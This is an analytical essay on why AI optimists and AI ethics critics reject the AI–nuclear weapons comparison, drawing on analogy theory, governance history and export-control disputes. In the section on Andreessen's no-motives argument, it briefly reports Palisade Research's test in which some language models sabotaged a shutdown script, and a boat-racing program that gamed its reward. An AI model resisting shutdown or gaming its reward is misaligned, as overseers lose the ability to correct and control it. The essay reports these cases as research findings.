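# Why AI optimists and AI ethics critics reject the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons

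## What the nuclear comparison claims, and what it takes to reject it

People who build, study and govern artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with nuclear weapons. Company heads warn of danger on a nuclear scale, officials speak of a new Manhattan Project (the American programme that built the first atomic bombs), and researchers study nuclear treaties for ways to govern AI. Analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but the nuclear comparison has prevailed, according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for the security-policy site War on the Rocks.

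AI optimists reject the comparison because they think it makes a useful tool sound like a weapon. Critics of the industry, many of whom work on AI ethics, reject it because they think it flatters AI companies and distracts from the harm their products already do.

The Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in building the most powerful AI systems. At a festival in Cannes in February 2024, the institute's Mark Brakel told a panel that humanity already handles some technologies with special care, such as human cloning and open-source nuclear research. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the analogy with nuclear weapons "ridiculous" because, he said, AI is meant to make people smarter, while the bomb is meant to destroy cities (Wodecki, *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*, 2024).

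The other scene comes from a podcast of May 2026, Bender and Hanna's *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-host Alex Hanna played a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders asking why countries had not agreed a treaty on AI, as they did on nuclear weapons in the Cold War. Their guest Maréchal, a technology-policy researcher, answered that nuclear weapons exist and sentient superintelligence does not. She added that nobody talks about bombs as if the bombs made decisions, whereas talk of runaway AI lets the people who build it and profit from it drop out of view. (Bender has also told the BBC that the companies' warnings are "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", a remark that Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) relays.)

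LeCun was defending AI, and Maréchal was accusing the people who sell it.

### Four claims under one phrase

"AI is like nuclear weapons" can mean at least four things, and speakers often mean several of them at once.

- AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, as Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* recounts. Elon Musk has gone further and called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, a Romanian report on an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*.
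- AI gives states comparable power. A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the present race "Manhattan Project 2"; Gibbons cites both.
- Governments can control AI by comparable means. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear activities around the world. Sanders's treaty belongs here too.
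- The makers of AI stand where the makers of the bomb stood. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and, as Digi24 reports, has compared himself with Leo Szilard, one of the physicists of the Manhattan Project.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology because its consequences may be catastrophic and irreversible, but that treaties like those used for arms control may be too slow for it. He therefore accepts the claim about danger and comes close to rejecting the one about control. Someone could also sincerely feel like Szilard while building a fairly ordinary product, which is roughly what the industry's critics suspect.

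The same fact can even weaken one claim and strengthen another. If anyone can copy an AI system cheaply, inspectors will struggle to keep track of it, which weakens the claim about control. More people could also misuse the copies, so the claim about danger, if anything, gets stronger.

The objections can be sorted the same way. Maréchal's point that superintelligence does not exist concerns danger. In the same conversation, Bender objected that nuclear treaties bind governments over their own conduct, while an AI treaty would have governments promise to regulate private companies. That objection concerns control, and someone could fully accept it and still think AI is as dangerous as the bomb. Among the optimists, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects a narrower comparison than LeCun does. Huang opposes American limits on chip exports, and Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang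 slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* describes him attacking a comparison between selling chips and selling bombs.

### What a bomb needs and what a model needs

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Material that can sustain this chain reaction is called fissile, and in practice that means enriched uranium or plutonium. A nuclear bomb forces enough of it together that the reaction accelerates out of control in about a millionth of a second. A reactor keeps the reaction steady and turns the heat into electricity.

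Nuclear reactors and bombs rely on the same physics but usually not the same fuel. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains the reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between three and five per cent of that isotope, while weapon designers want about ninety per cent. Enrichment takes large industrial plants, and nobody can make a nuclear bomb without fissile material, so inspectors concentrate on the material and the plants.

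An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer trains the model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the numbers until the output becomes useful. Training and running a model require processing power, called compute, which specialised chips supply. The most capable models need enormous amounts of it. A developer can keep the finished weights on its own machines and sell access to the model, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, run and alter.

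People who want to control AI the way nuclear weapons are controlled usually compare compute to fissile material, since both are physical, expensive and hard to make. The comparison works fairly well until training ends, then gets worse, because a bomb contains its plutonium but a model does not contain the chips that trained it. A second bomb needs more plutonium, while a second copy of a model needs only storage space and enough chips to run it. Makrehchi draws a similar contrast in how the two technologies spread, since fission demands rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models can be distributed cheaply once someone has released the weights.

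### When a difference matters

It is easy to go on listing differences like these, and much of the public argument consists of doing so. Whether a given difference damages the comparison depends on how arguments from analogy work. Paul Bartha's article on the subject, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), sets out a standard form, which goes roughly like this:

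1. The source, S, resembles the target, T, in some known ways.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. So T plausibly has Q as well, or something like it.

Here S is nuclear technology and T is AI. The conclusion never follows with certainty. "Plausibly" can mean either that the similarity makes Q more probable or only that Q deserves serious consideration.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse laid out arguments by analogy in a table with a column for each of the two things being compared. The rows show their likenesses and differences, and each column shows how the features of one thing are connected, usually causally. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Those likenesses are real, but how far they support his conclusion depends on whether such features have anything to do with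 why Earth has life, which is a connection within Earth's column.

Counting likenesses and differences does not work, because some of them have no bearing on the conclusion. Hesse instead required observable likenesses between the two things, a causal connection in the source between those likenesses and the inferred feature, and no known difference in what is "essential" to the source. For example, physicists learned a good deal about heat by treating it as a flowing fluid, but then discovered that heat is not conserved. Hesse thought this made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

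Bartha thinks her last requirement is too strict, because what counts as essential depends on how the analogy is used. Rectangles and boxes differ in many basic ways, but a geometer who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter can sensibly guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha's own account requires a clear connection, in the source, between the known similarities and the inferred feature. It also requires that nothing critical to that connection is known to be missing from the target.

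Someone who objects that AI differs from nuclear weapons therefore has to name the conclusion they dispute and show that it depends on the two being alike in that respect. Only then is the difference relevant. Other differences, however striking, leave the conclusion as well supported as before. Even a relevant difference removes only one reason to believe the conclusion and doesn't show that it is false, since AI might be very dangerous for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

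Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as holding when the same relations hold among two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The core of a bomb is metal and an AI model is not, but this difference does not refute the claim about danger, because being metal is not why a bomb kills. Nerve gas and smallpox also kill, and neither is metal.

Inspectors can weigh uranium, seal its containers and detect its radiation because it is a physical substance. An AI model is a file, which can be copied while the original stays in place. The conclusion that inspectors could account for AI models as they account for uranium does depend on models resembling uranium in this respect, so it fails.

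The nuclear comparison is weaker for chips but does not fail, because chips are physical objects. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the argument of Sastry and colleagues that chips are easier to regulate than data and algorithms because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

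### A defence that does not need close likeness

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She responds to critics that much of this work never relied on the similarity they dispute.

She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and checked the reference lists of those she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendations, or argue for extending existing agreements to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

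The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- The early years of a transformative technology. Researchers study the period after the discovery of fission in 1938, when physicists could see that a bomb was possible, and the failed attempts at international control after 1945.
- International security and strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which each side held back because the other could destroy it in return. In their version rival states refrain from grabbing for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure.
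- International institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the favourite model and also the most criticised one.
- Domestic safety regulation, where the precedents are nuclear power stations, their licensing and their liability law, and the bomb hardly figures.

Hatz takes the differences seriously. Critics point out that AI has uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, that it changes fast and unpredictably, and that experts disagree about its risks. No event involving AI has forced agreement on the danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

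Her central finding is that the comparison has three uses that require only some similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing rivalry between states, and it provides warnings about what fails. It also makes ambitious proposals discussable, because serious people once proposed equally ambitious things for nuclear technology.

The defence is at its best on warnings. In 1946 the United States put forward the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials of fission and held a monopoly of all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the works in the review, conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance, and they expect rivals to react in the same way to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Bartha's conditions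 are easy to apply here. What connects the plan to its failure is the suspicion between rival states, and that suspicion does not depend on whether the technology is metal or software. A list of differences between uranium and AI leaves the lesson alone. (It remains a lesson from a single case, a limitation that some of the reviewed authors admit.)

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two differ. A scholar who rejects the idea of an IAEA for AI after working out why it would struggle with software has still learned something from the comparison.

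The other two uses of the comparison depend on more than Hatz allows, because each is justified only if the claim about power or the claim about danger is already roughly right. Deterrence between AI powers is worth theorising about only if AI gives states something like decisive power. A world monopoly over advanced chips would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty. Niels Bohr once urged Churchill and Roosevelt to accept international control of atomic energy, but that is a reason to discuss a chip monopoly only if the stakes are similar.

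Hatz's review reports the belief that AI could be catastrophically dangerous, but does not test it or offer independent support for it. The writers it covers usually point out that both technologies are transformative, have civilian and military uses, came out of scientific breakthroughs and matter strategically. None of these similarities explains why nuclear weapons are dangerous. Electricity is also transformative, came out of science and serves both hospitals and armies, yet nobody concludes that it could end civilisation. Hatz notes that writers often turn to nuclear history because they think AI could cause a catastrophe on the same scale as nuclear weapons. That may be a sensible reason for choosing a precedent, but it makes the danger a premise, so they cannot then cite the precedent as evidence for it.

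Her selection could hardly have tested the comparison, because the inclusion criteria favour authors who had already found it useful. Someone who thinks the comparison worthless has little reason to write a detailed study of a nuclear case and end it with recommendations for AI. The selected work can show how people use the comparison, but whether AI could kill on the scale of a nuclear war depends on what AI systems can do, who controls them and what defences they face.

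## The argument that AI is only mathematics and code

Some optimists think that what AI is made of settles the question of whether it is dangerous. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published the best-known version of this argument in June 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. Most of the essay is about jobs, inequality, speech and China, and it mentions plutonium only once, but two of its arguments bear on the nuclear comparison. The firm evidently still stands by these arguments, since its podcast about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (a16z, 2023), came out again in January 2026.

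Andreessen calls AI quite possibly the most important thing civilisation has created, and he agrees that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will do harm with it. Later that month, according to Fortune (2023), he said it may be the most powerful technology ever invented but is still just a "technical development" that responds to prompts. He thinks people wrongly conclude from AI's power that the machines will turn on humanity and that governments must stop them from spreading.

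### Two arguments in one essay

The no-motives argument is about an AI system that attacks people of its own accord. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI is mathematics and code running on computers, which people build, own, use and control.
2. Only living things, shaped by billions of years of evolution to fight for survival, have wants or goals of their own.
3. So AI has no wants or goals.
4. Something without wants or goals cannot decide to kill anyone.
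5. So AI will not decide to kill humanity.

The no-plutonium argument is about people who use AI to do harm. The essay's text on the a16z website supplies these steps, some of them only implied:

1. A government can stop a dangerous capability from spreading only if it can deny people something they need for it.
2. Bomb-makers need plutonium or something like it, which is hard to come by.
3. AI needs only mathematics and code, which anyone can get from free courses, published papers and open-source software.
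4. So a government could stop AI from spreading only by monitoring and controlling all computers.
5. A government with that much control would leave no free society to protect.
6. So governments should instead prosecute the crimes that people commit with AI, and use AI for defence.

Andreessen adds that every proposed bad use of AI he knows of is already illegal. He suggests defending against such uses with cryptographic signatures, which would let people prove that a video is real, and with major efforts in cybersecurity and protection against biological attack.

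The no-plutonium argument ends with prosecution as the remedy. Prosecution works only if every dangerous AI system has a criminal behind it, so this remedy depends on the no-motives argument being right.

### A program can pursue a goal without wanting anything

Andreessen's argument that AI has no motives is an odd reply to the nuclear comparison, because a hydrogen bomb has no motives either and is still dangerous. The argument is relevant only to the fear that an AI system might do great harm without anyone intending it, and bombs illustrate that fear poorly. Still, some people who mention AI and nuclear war together have that fear in mind, so it matters whether he is right.

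Calling AI mathematics doesn't by itself show much about whether it is dangerous. The design of a hydrogen bomb is physics, and it is as harmless on paper as the equations behind an AI model. The damage comes from a bomb built to that design, or from a program that runs on real machines and can move money or write other programs. A human brain is only chemistry in the same sense. What a thing is made of may rule out some kinds of harm, such as radiation from a computer file, but it isn't enough to predict what the thing will do.

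The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that goals come from life and evolution. The word "goal" can mean something a creature desires, or an outcome that a system steers towards, changing course when something gets in the way. Only the second meaning matters for safety. A chess program defends its queen without feeling anything about it, and a heat-seeking missile steers towards its target without wanting to hit it.

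Developers also don't write most of a modern system's behaviour by hand. They reward or correct its output during training, and the system sometimes learns a goal they did not intend. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over, although nobody had written an instruction to do so. Its boat crashed into others and caught fire, but it scored about 20 per cent higher than human players.

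Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a test in 2025 that comes closer to what worries people. The researchers gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Some OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on, in a few runs even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The setting was artificial, and the models may have done this simply because training had rewarded them for finishing tasks. If so, a model can interfere with its off switch without any fear of death, a possibility that Andreessen's argument leaves out.

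Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, found an inconsistency in it. Andreessen promises every child an infinitely patient and compassionate AI tutor, but a few pages later he says that AI is a machine that will no more come alive than a toaster will. Jacobs accepts Andreessen's conclusion, because he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks Andreessen has given no reason for it. The charge of inconsistency may be a little harsh, since a generous reader can take "compassionate" as shorthand for how the tutor behaves. But that reader should also allow other people to say that an AI system "wants" something in the same sense.

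Andreessen is partly right. Animals try to stay alive and compete for rank because doing so helped their ancestors leave more offspring. A trained model has no such ancestry, so nobody should assume that it resents its makers or craves power as a human tyrant does. Stories like *Frankenstein*, which Andreessen mentions, encourage that assumption.

People who fear AI therefore need a different account of where the danger comes from. The usual one is that a system with a goal has reason to seek whatever helps it reach that goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. How worrying this is depends on how persistently real systems pursue goals, and a chatbot that answers one question and stops gives little cause for alarm. Language models also learn from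 human writing, so they may pick up human-sounding motives by imitation, without having evolved them.

Andreessen also reasonably asks what would falsify the fear of killer AI. Experiments like Palisade's can test some of the claims behind that fear, such as whether models resist shutdown, but no experiment tests extinction directly.

### Classified physics and the hydrogen bomb article

The no-plutonium argument is easier to check, because governments have tried to restrict knowledge before. In the nuclear case, physicists themselves began the restrictions. The discoverers of plutonium wrote up their work for the *Physical Review* soon after December 1940, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to a review in *Inference* (2021) of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy.

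In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress turned the practice into law with a category called restricted data. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, quotes the definition in force since 1954, which covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (roughly, fissile material), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that the government has removed from the category.

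A document normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data can be "born secret", so an idea may fall under the law from the moment someone has it. When the government relied on this theory in 1979, Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained to lawyers that it needed to prove only that the information fitted the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute required, not that anyone had classified the information or taken it from the government. Even foreign scientists could in principle break the law, as Physics World points out, and Americans whose research strayed into restricted subjects could find their own work off-limits.

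From the 1960s, some companies hoped to make money from centrifuges that separate isotopes and from laser-driven fusion, but they came up against closely guarded secrets, as Wilson (2021) describes in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. KMS Industries, a Michigan company that worked on laser fusion, faced legal threats, blocked patents and growing debts.

So a government can restrict an area of science, but keeping it secret is harder. The US government faced this problem when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the journalist and activist who wrote it, had little training in physics and no security clearance. He had interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had worked out the bomb's key design concept with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. The government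 went to court, and in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren stopped publication.

Warren knew of no American court that had restrained a publication in this way before. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that don't work, and he considered even a delay valuable with a weapon of this kind. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, which people could later repair, but wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war.

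Physicists disagreed about the danger. Morland writes in *The 1979 Bethe* that Hans Bethe, one of the most respected of them, supported suppression, while Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory, became the star witness for publication.

The magazine asked Warren to lift the order, arguing that "the secret is out", as the later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin worded it. Plenty of evidence supported this. According to the magazine's own account, The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the government admitted that it had mistakenly declassified scores of documents at least as revealing and put them on library shelves. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources for the secret. According to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the Department of Energy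 classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. After another newspaper printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, the government gave up, and the article came out in November.

The censorship failed, but the hydrogen bomb did not then spread widely. Wellerstein gave the likely reason in an interview with D'Agostino (2021), saying that written information is rarely enough to make a bomb because a country must combine it with practical skill and a huge industrial effort. Countries' success or failure in getting nuclear weapons has often been due to cost, politics, treaties, allies and sabotage, and usually not to written secrets. He allows that secrecy may have slowed some countries and given diplomacy more time, but says that evidence for this is hard to find. Warren had noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first one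 exploded. He took this as a sign that the secret was hard to obtain, but the difficulty of building the weapon would explain it just as well.

All this partly supports Andreessen. Materials and industry seem to have mattered more than secrets, and according to Wilson, Oppenheimer argued after the war for a strategy focused more on materials than on documents.

In the same interview, however, Wellerstein mentioned an exception that is more relevant to AI, the computer virus. Its code is already the finished technology, so whoever has the code has the virus. The trained weights of an AI model are similar, though they need chips to run on. The methods for training a model are more like a bomb design, because someone who has read every paper still needs skill, data and a great many chips.

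Andreessen's phrase "math and code" covers both the methods and the weights, and his argument is much stronger for the methods. No government could realistically recall the courses and papers that teach them. But a company can keep its weights secret, and nobody can get a copy by reading the papers. Secrecy might therefore work better for weights than it did for bomb designs, at least until the first leak.

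### When encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption is in one way a closer precedent for AI than nuclear weapons are, because it really is mathematics and code and needs no material like plutonium. In the early 1990s the United States listed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Companies could usually sell abroad only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Andreessen had direct experience of these rules because he co-founded Netscape, whose web browser came in an American edition with strong encryption and an international one with weak encryption.

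US export rules did not keep the mathematics of encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and people abroad soon had copies. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The rules exempted printed books, so PGP's supporters printed its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

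Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. The next year a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, the same kind of restraint that Warren had imposed on *The Progressive*. In 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with her.

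People sometimes overstate Bernstein's victory. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, in January 2000, the government relaxed the rules so that people could publish encryption source code as long as they notified it. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question. The appeals judges had also stressed that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and they declined to say that all software is expressive. People don't read an AI model's billions of weights to learn what their author thinks, so it is far from clear that Bernstein's argument would protect them.

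The controls were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, and they failed within about a decade. They did slow its use in ordinary products. They also left a lasting security flaw, as researchers found in 2015 that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak export keys of the 1990s.

Andreessen can fairly cite this episode as evidence that software spreads despite controls. But the government had some effect without monitoring every computer, because it required licences and large companies were cautious. The argument that AI needs only mathematics and code, and so could be controlled only through total surveillance, holds only if the aim is to stop every copy. Slowing the spread is a more modest aim, and whether it justifies the burden of controls depends on the danger. It could help a good deal if harm grows with the number of careless or malicious users, but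 would only gain time if one copy in the wrong hands could cause a catastrophe.

### "Regulating mathematics" in the AI disputes since 2024

Andreessen says American officials have considered treating AI as they once treated nuclear physics. In December 2024, he told the journalist Bari Weiss on The Free Press's podcast about his meetings with the Biden administration that May. The meetings left him "very scared" and helped persuade him to endorse Donald Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

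He says the officials wanted two or three large companies to provide AI under close government control. In a second interview, which Mind Matters quotes, he recalls objecting that nobody could ban open-source AI because it was just mathematics and code on the internet. He says they replied, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War", and added that they would do the same for mathematics or AI if they had to.

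The evidence for the remark is Andreessen's own account. TechCrunch noted that it was unclear whom he had met and how they remembered the conversation. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reports that he and his partner Ben Horowitz have said they met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, but this does not establish who made the remark. According to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*, Sam Altman disputed Andreessen's account of the meetings, though Altman was not one of the officials and his company stood to gain from the alleged plan.

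An official could well have said it, since the law on restricted data did something of the kind. But "entire areas of physics" is an exaggeration, because universities kept teaching and publishing nuclear physics throughout the Cold War. The administration's public policy was also much milder. In July 2024, an agency of the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. In January 2025, the department put the weights of the most capable closed models under export control, but it exempted models whose weights were already public, and the Trump administration dropped the rule a few months later.

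California's SB 1047, debated in 2024, would have made developers of the largest AI models write and follow safety plans. It identified those models partly by how many arithmetic operations their training took, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, so opponents could say that the state was regulating mathematics. But the threshold was meant to pick out companies that spend more than $100 million on training one model, and the bill would not have restricted mathematics in general.

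Fortune (2024) reports that Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, later acknowledged that as a venture capitalist he was clearly biased and should not drive the conversation about AI policy, though he had been driving it on this bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main stated objection was that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. That objection concerned where to regulate, not whether a state can regulate mathematics. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law with the same threshold, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

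In March 2026, the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026) recalled Andreessen's story during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration over military use of the company's AI. In June, the administration, which Andreessen had endorsed, moved partway towards what he had warned of. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which were in effect a licensing regime that could extend to other AI companies. Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with what AFP's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration* (2026) describes as a national security order.

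Lutnick could use a letter instead of force because Anthropic ran the models itself and could switch off access. A letter could not have recalled an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, so the argument that AI has no equivalent of plutonium remains strong for those models.

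## The argument that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon

Andreessen's argument rests on what AI is made of, but many other people reject the nuclear comparison because of what AI can do for people. Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads through most of the economy and keeps improving for decades, as steam engines, electricity and computers did. If AI is one of these technologies, treating it as a kind of bomb seems as mistaken as treating electricity as a weapon because it can be used to kill people.

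Some people who make this argument say only that AI has good uses. Others add an account of how military advantage works, and two computer scientists at Princeton have developed a theory of how slowly new technology changes the world.

### Bombs, reactors and uranium

At Cannes, LeCun called the analogy "ridiculous", agreeing with another panellist, Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics. According to Wodecki, Rossi had said that a nuclear weapon is one specific application of a wider technology, whereas people can apply AI in many ways. LeCun added that any powerful technology can do good or harm, and that people should ask whether humanity would be better off with AI or without it.

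Rossi is right that people often compare a whole technology with a single device. The obvious fix is to compare AI with nuclear technology as a whole, and the bomb with something specific that people could make with AI, such as a program that shuts down power grids. But then good uses no longer distinguish AI from nuclear technology, since hospitals treat cancer with radioactive isotopes and reactors supply cities with electricity.

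LeCun's contrast between making people smarter and wiping out cities works better against some nuclear comparisons than others. It is a good objection to comparing AI with bombs, at least when the comparison is used to support a ban, because a ban on AI, unlike a ban on privately owned bombs, would deprive people of something useful. The objection is weaker against a comparison with reactors, because their builders also mean to help people, and governments license and inspect reactors anyway. It is weaker still against a comparison with enriched uranium, which is fuel at one concentration and bomb material at another. The IAEA exists largely because countries wanted the fuel. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech as a way to share the benefits of nuclear technology. Someone who compares AI chips with enriched uranium has therefore already granted that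 the chips are useful.

LeCun's better-off test has a similar gap. Most people would say humanity is better off with chemistry, but they still want a ban on nerve gas. Brakel answered on the panel that he was talking about a possible disaster, not a certain one, and a long list of benefits doesn't make a possible disaster less likely.

In a guest lecture at Stanford in 2026, Huang applied this argument to chips, rejecting Amodei's comparison of selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang said a billion people own Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), and that he recommends them to his own children but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

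The line shows only that one GPU is not a bomb. A teenager's graphics card differs from a data centre full of AI chips roughly as a smoke detector, which often contains a speck of radioactive americium, differs from a plutonium plant. One reader joked in a comment under the article that a single GPU is like 0.001 per cent of an atomic bomb factory, and the reader is right that quantity matters.

Huang also made a more relevant argument, that the Chinese military would avoid American chips, much as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems. Jowi Morales, who wrote the article, counters with public documents showing that Chinese universities with deep ties to the country's military industry acquired servers with Nvidia's A100 chips. Unlike the chips' popularity among gamers, these documents are evidence about who ends up with the hardware.

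Huang could have raised another weakness in Amodei's comparison. A state that buys a bomb can threaten its neighbours immediately, but a state that buys chips must first train or copy a model and then find a military use for it that works.

### Does being slightly ahead in AI matter?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked at the Pentagon, and military technology researcher Lauren Kahn make a broader argument of this kind in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They begin with an interviewer asking Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. Hassabis responded by recommending an international body modeled on the IAEA.

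Part of their case is that AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. They admit that nuclear fission isn't inherently a weapon either, but weapons are its most important use in world politics, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They expect that most uses of AI will probably be commercial, and that many of the military ones will be tasks like helping officers make decisions.

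This is a better argument than Rossi's because it holds even though reactors are useful too. It also matters for policy, since strict controls on nuclear technology inconvenience a small part of the economy, while equally strict controls on AI would burden nearly all of it. But the argument doesn't show how bad the worst use of AI could be. If one application in ten thousand could kill millions of people, the other 9,999 would not make that one safer.

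Horowitz and Kahn think the worry that AI might help unskilled people towards weapons of mass destruction deserves attention but may turn out to be hypothetical. They argue that AI is only one of several things that can help a country get such weapons. Having more physics PhDs is another, they say, yet "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons". But governments do regulate some advanced degrees. Britain, for example, makes students from many countries obtain security clearance before they take postgraduate courses in subjects such as nuclear physics. It also takes years to train one physicist to PhD level, while a developer can copy a model overnight.

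Their more original argument is that AI has no threshold like the one a country crosses when it gets its first nuclear weapon. Even one old, crude bomb changes how other states deal with that country. Horowitz and Kahn cite June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites because they had long feared that Iran would get that far. The strategic value of aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity has always depended on how well they work, and Horowitz and Kahn think the same is true of AI.

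The contrast slightly oversimplifies nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union held more than 60,000 warheads between them in the mid-1980s and spent fortunes on accuracy, submarines and early warning, which would have made no sense if the first bomb had settled everything. Still, the first bomb does bring a jump in capability, and nobody has yet shown a comparable jump in AI. This difference matters to anyone who wants a new Manhattan Project, because the original had a definite end point. If AI's value rises gradually, a country that is a few months behind loses little.

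A country that trails in a technology without a threshold, meaning one whose value rises smoothly, loses little as long as the gap stays small. But a lead can still be decisive if the value rises steeply and one side gets far enough ahead before the other catches up. Machine guns are one of Horowitz and Kahn's examples of a technology without a threshold. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, artillery and modern rifles won in a morning, killing around ten thousand men and losing fewer than fifty.

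In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, might come to dominate every other state. Their reason is that AI may learn to do AI research. If each system helps to build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement, a lead of a few months could keep growing.

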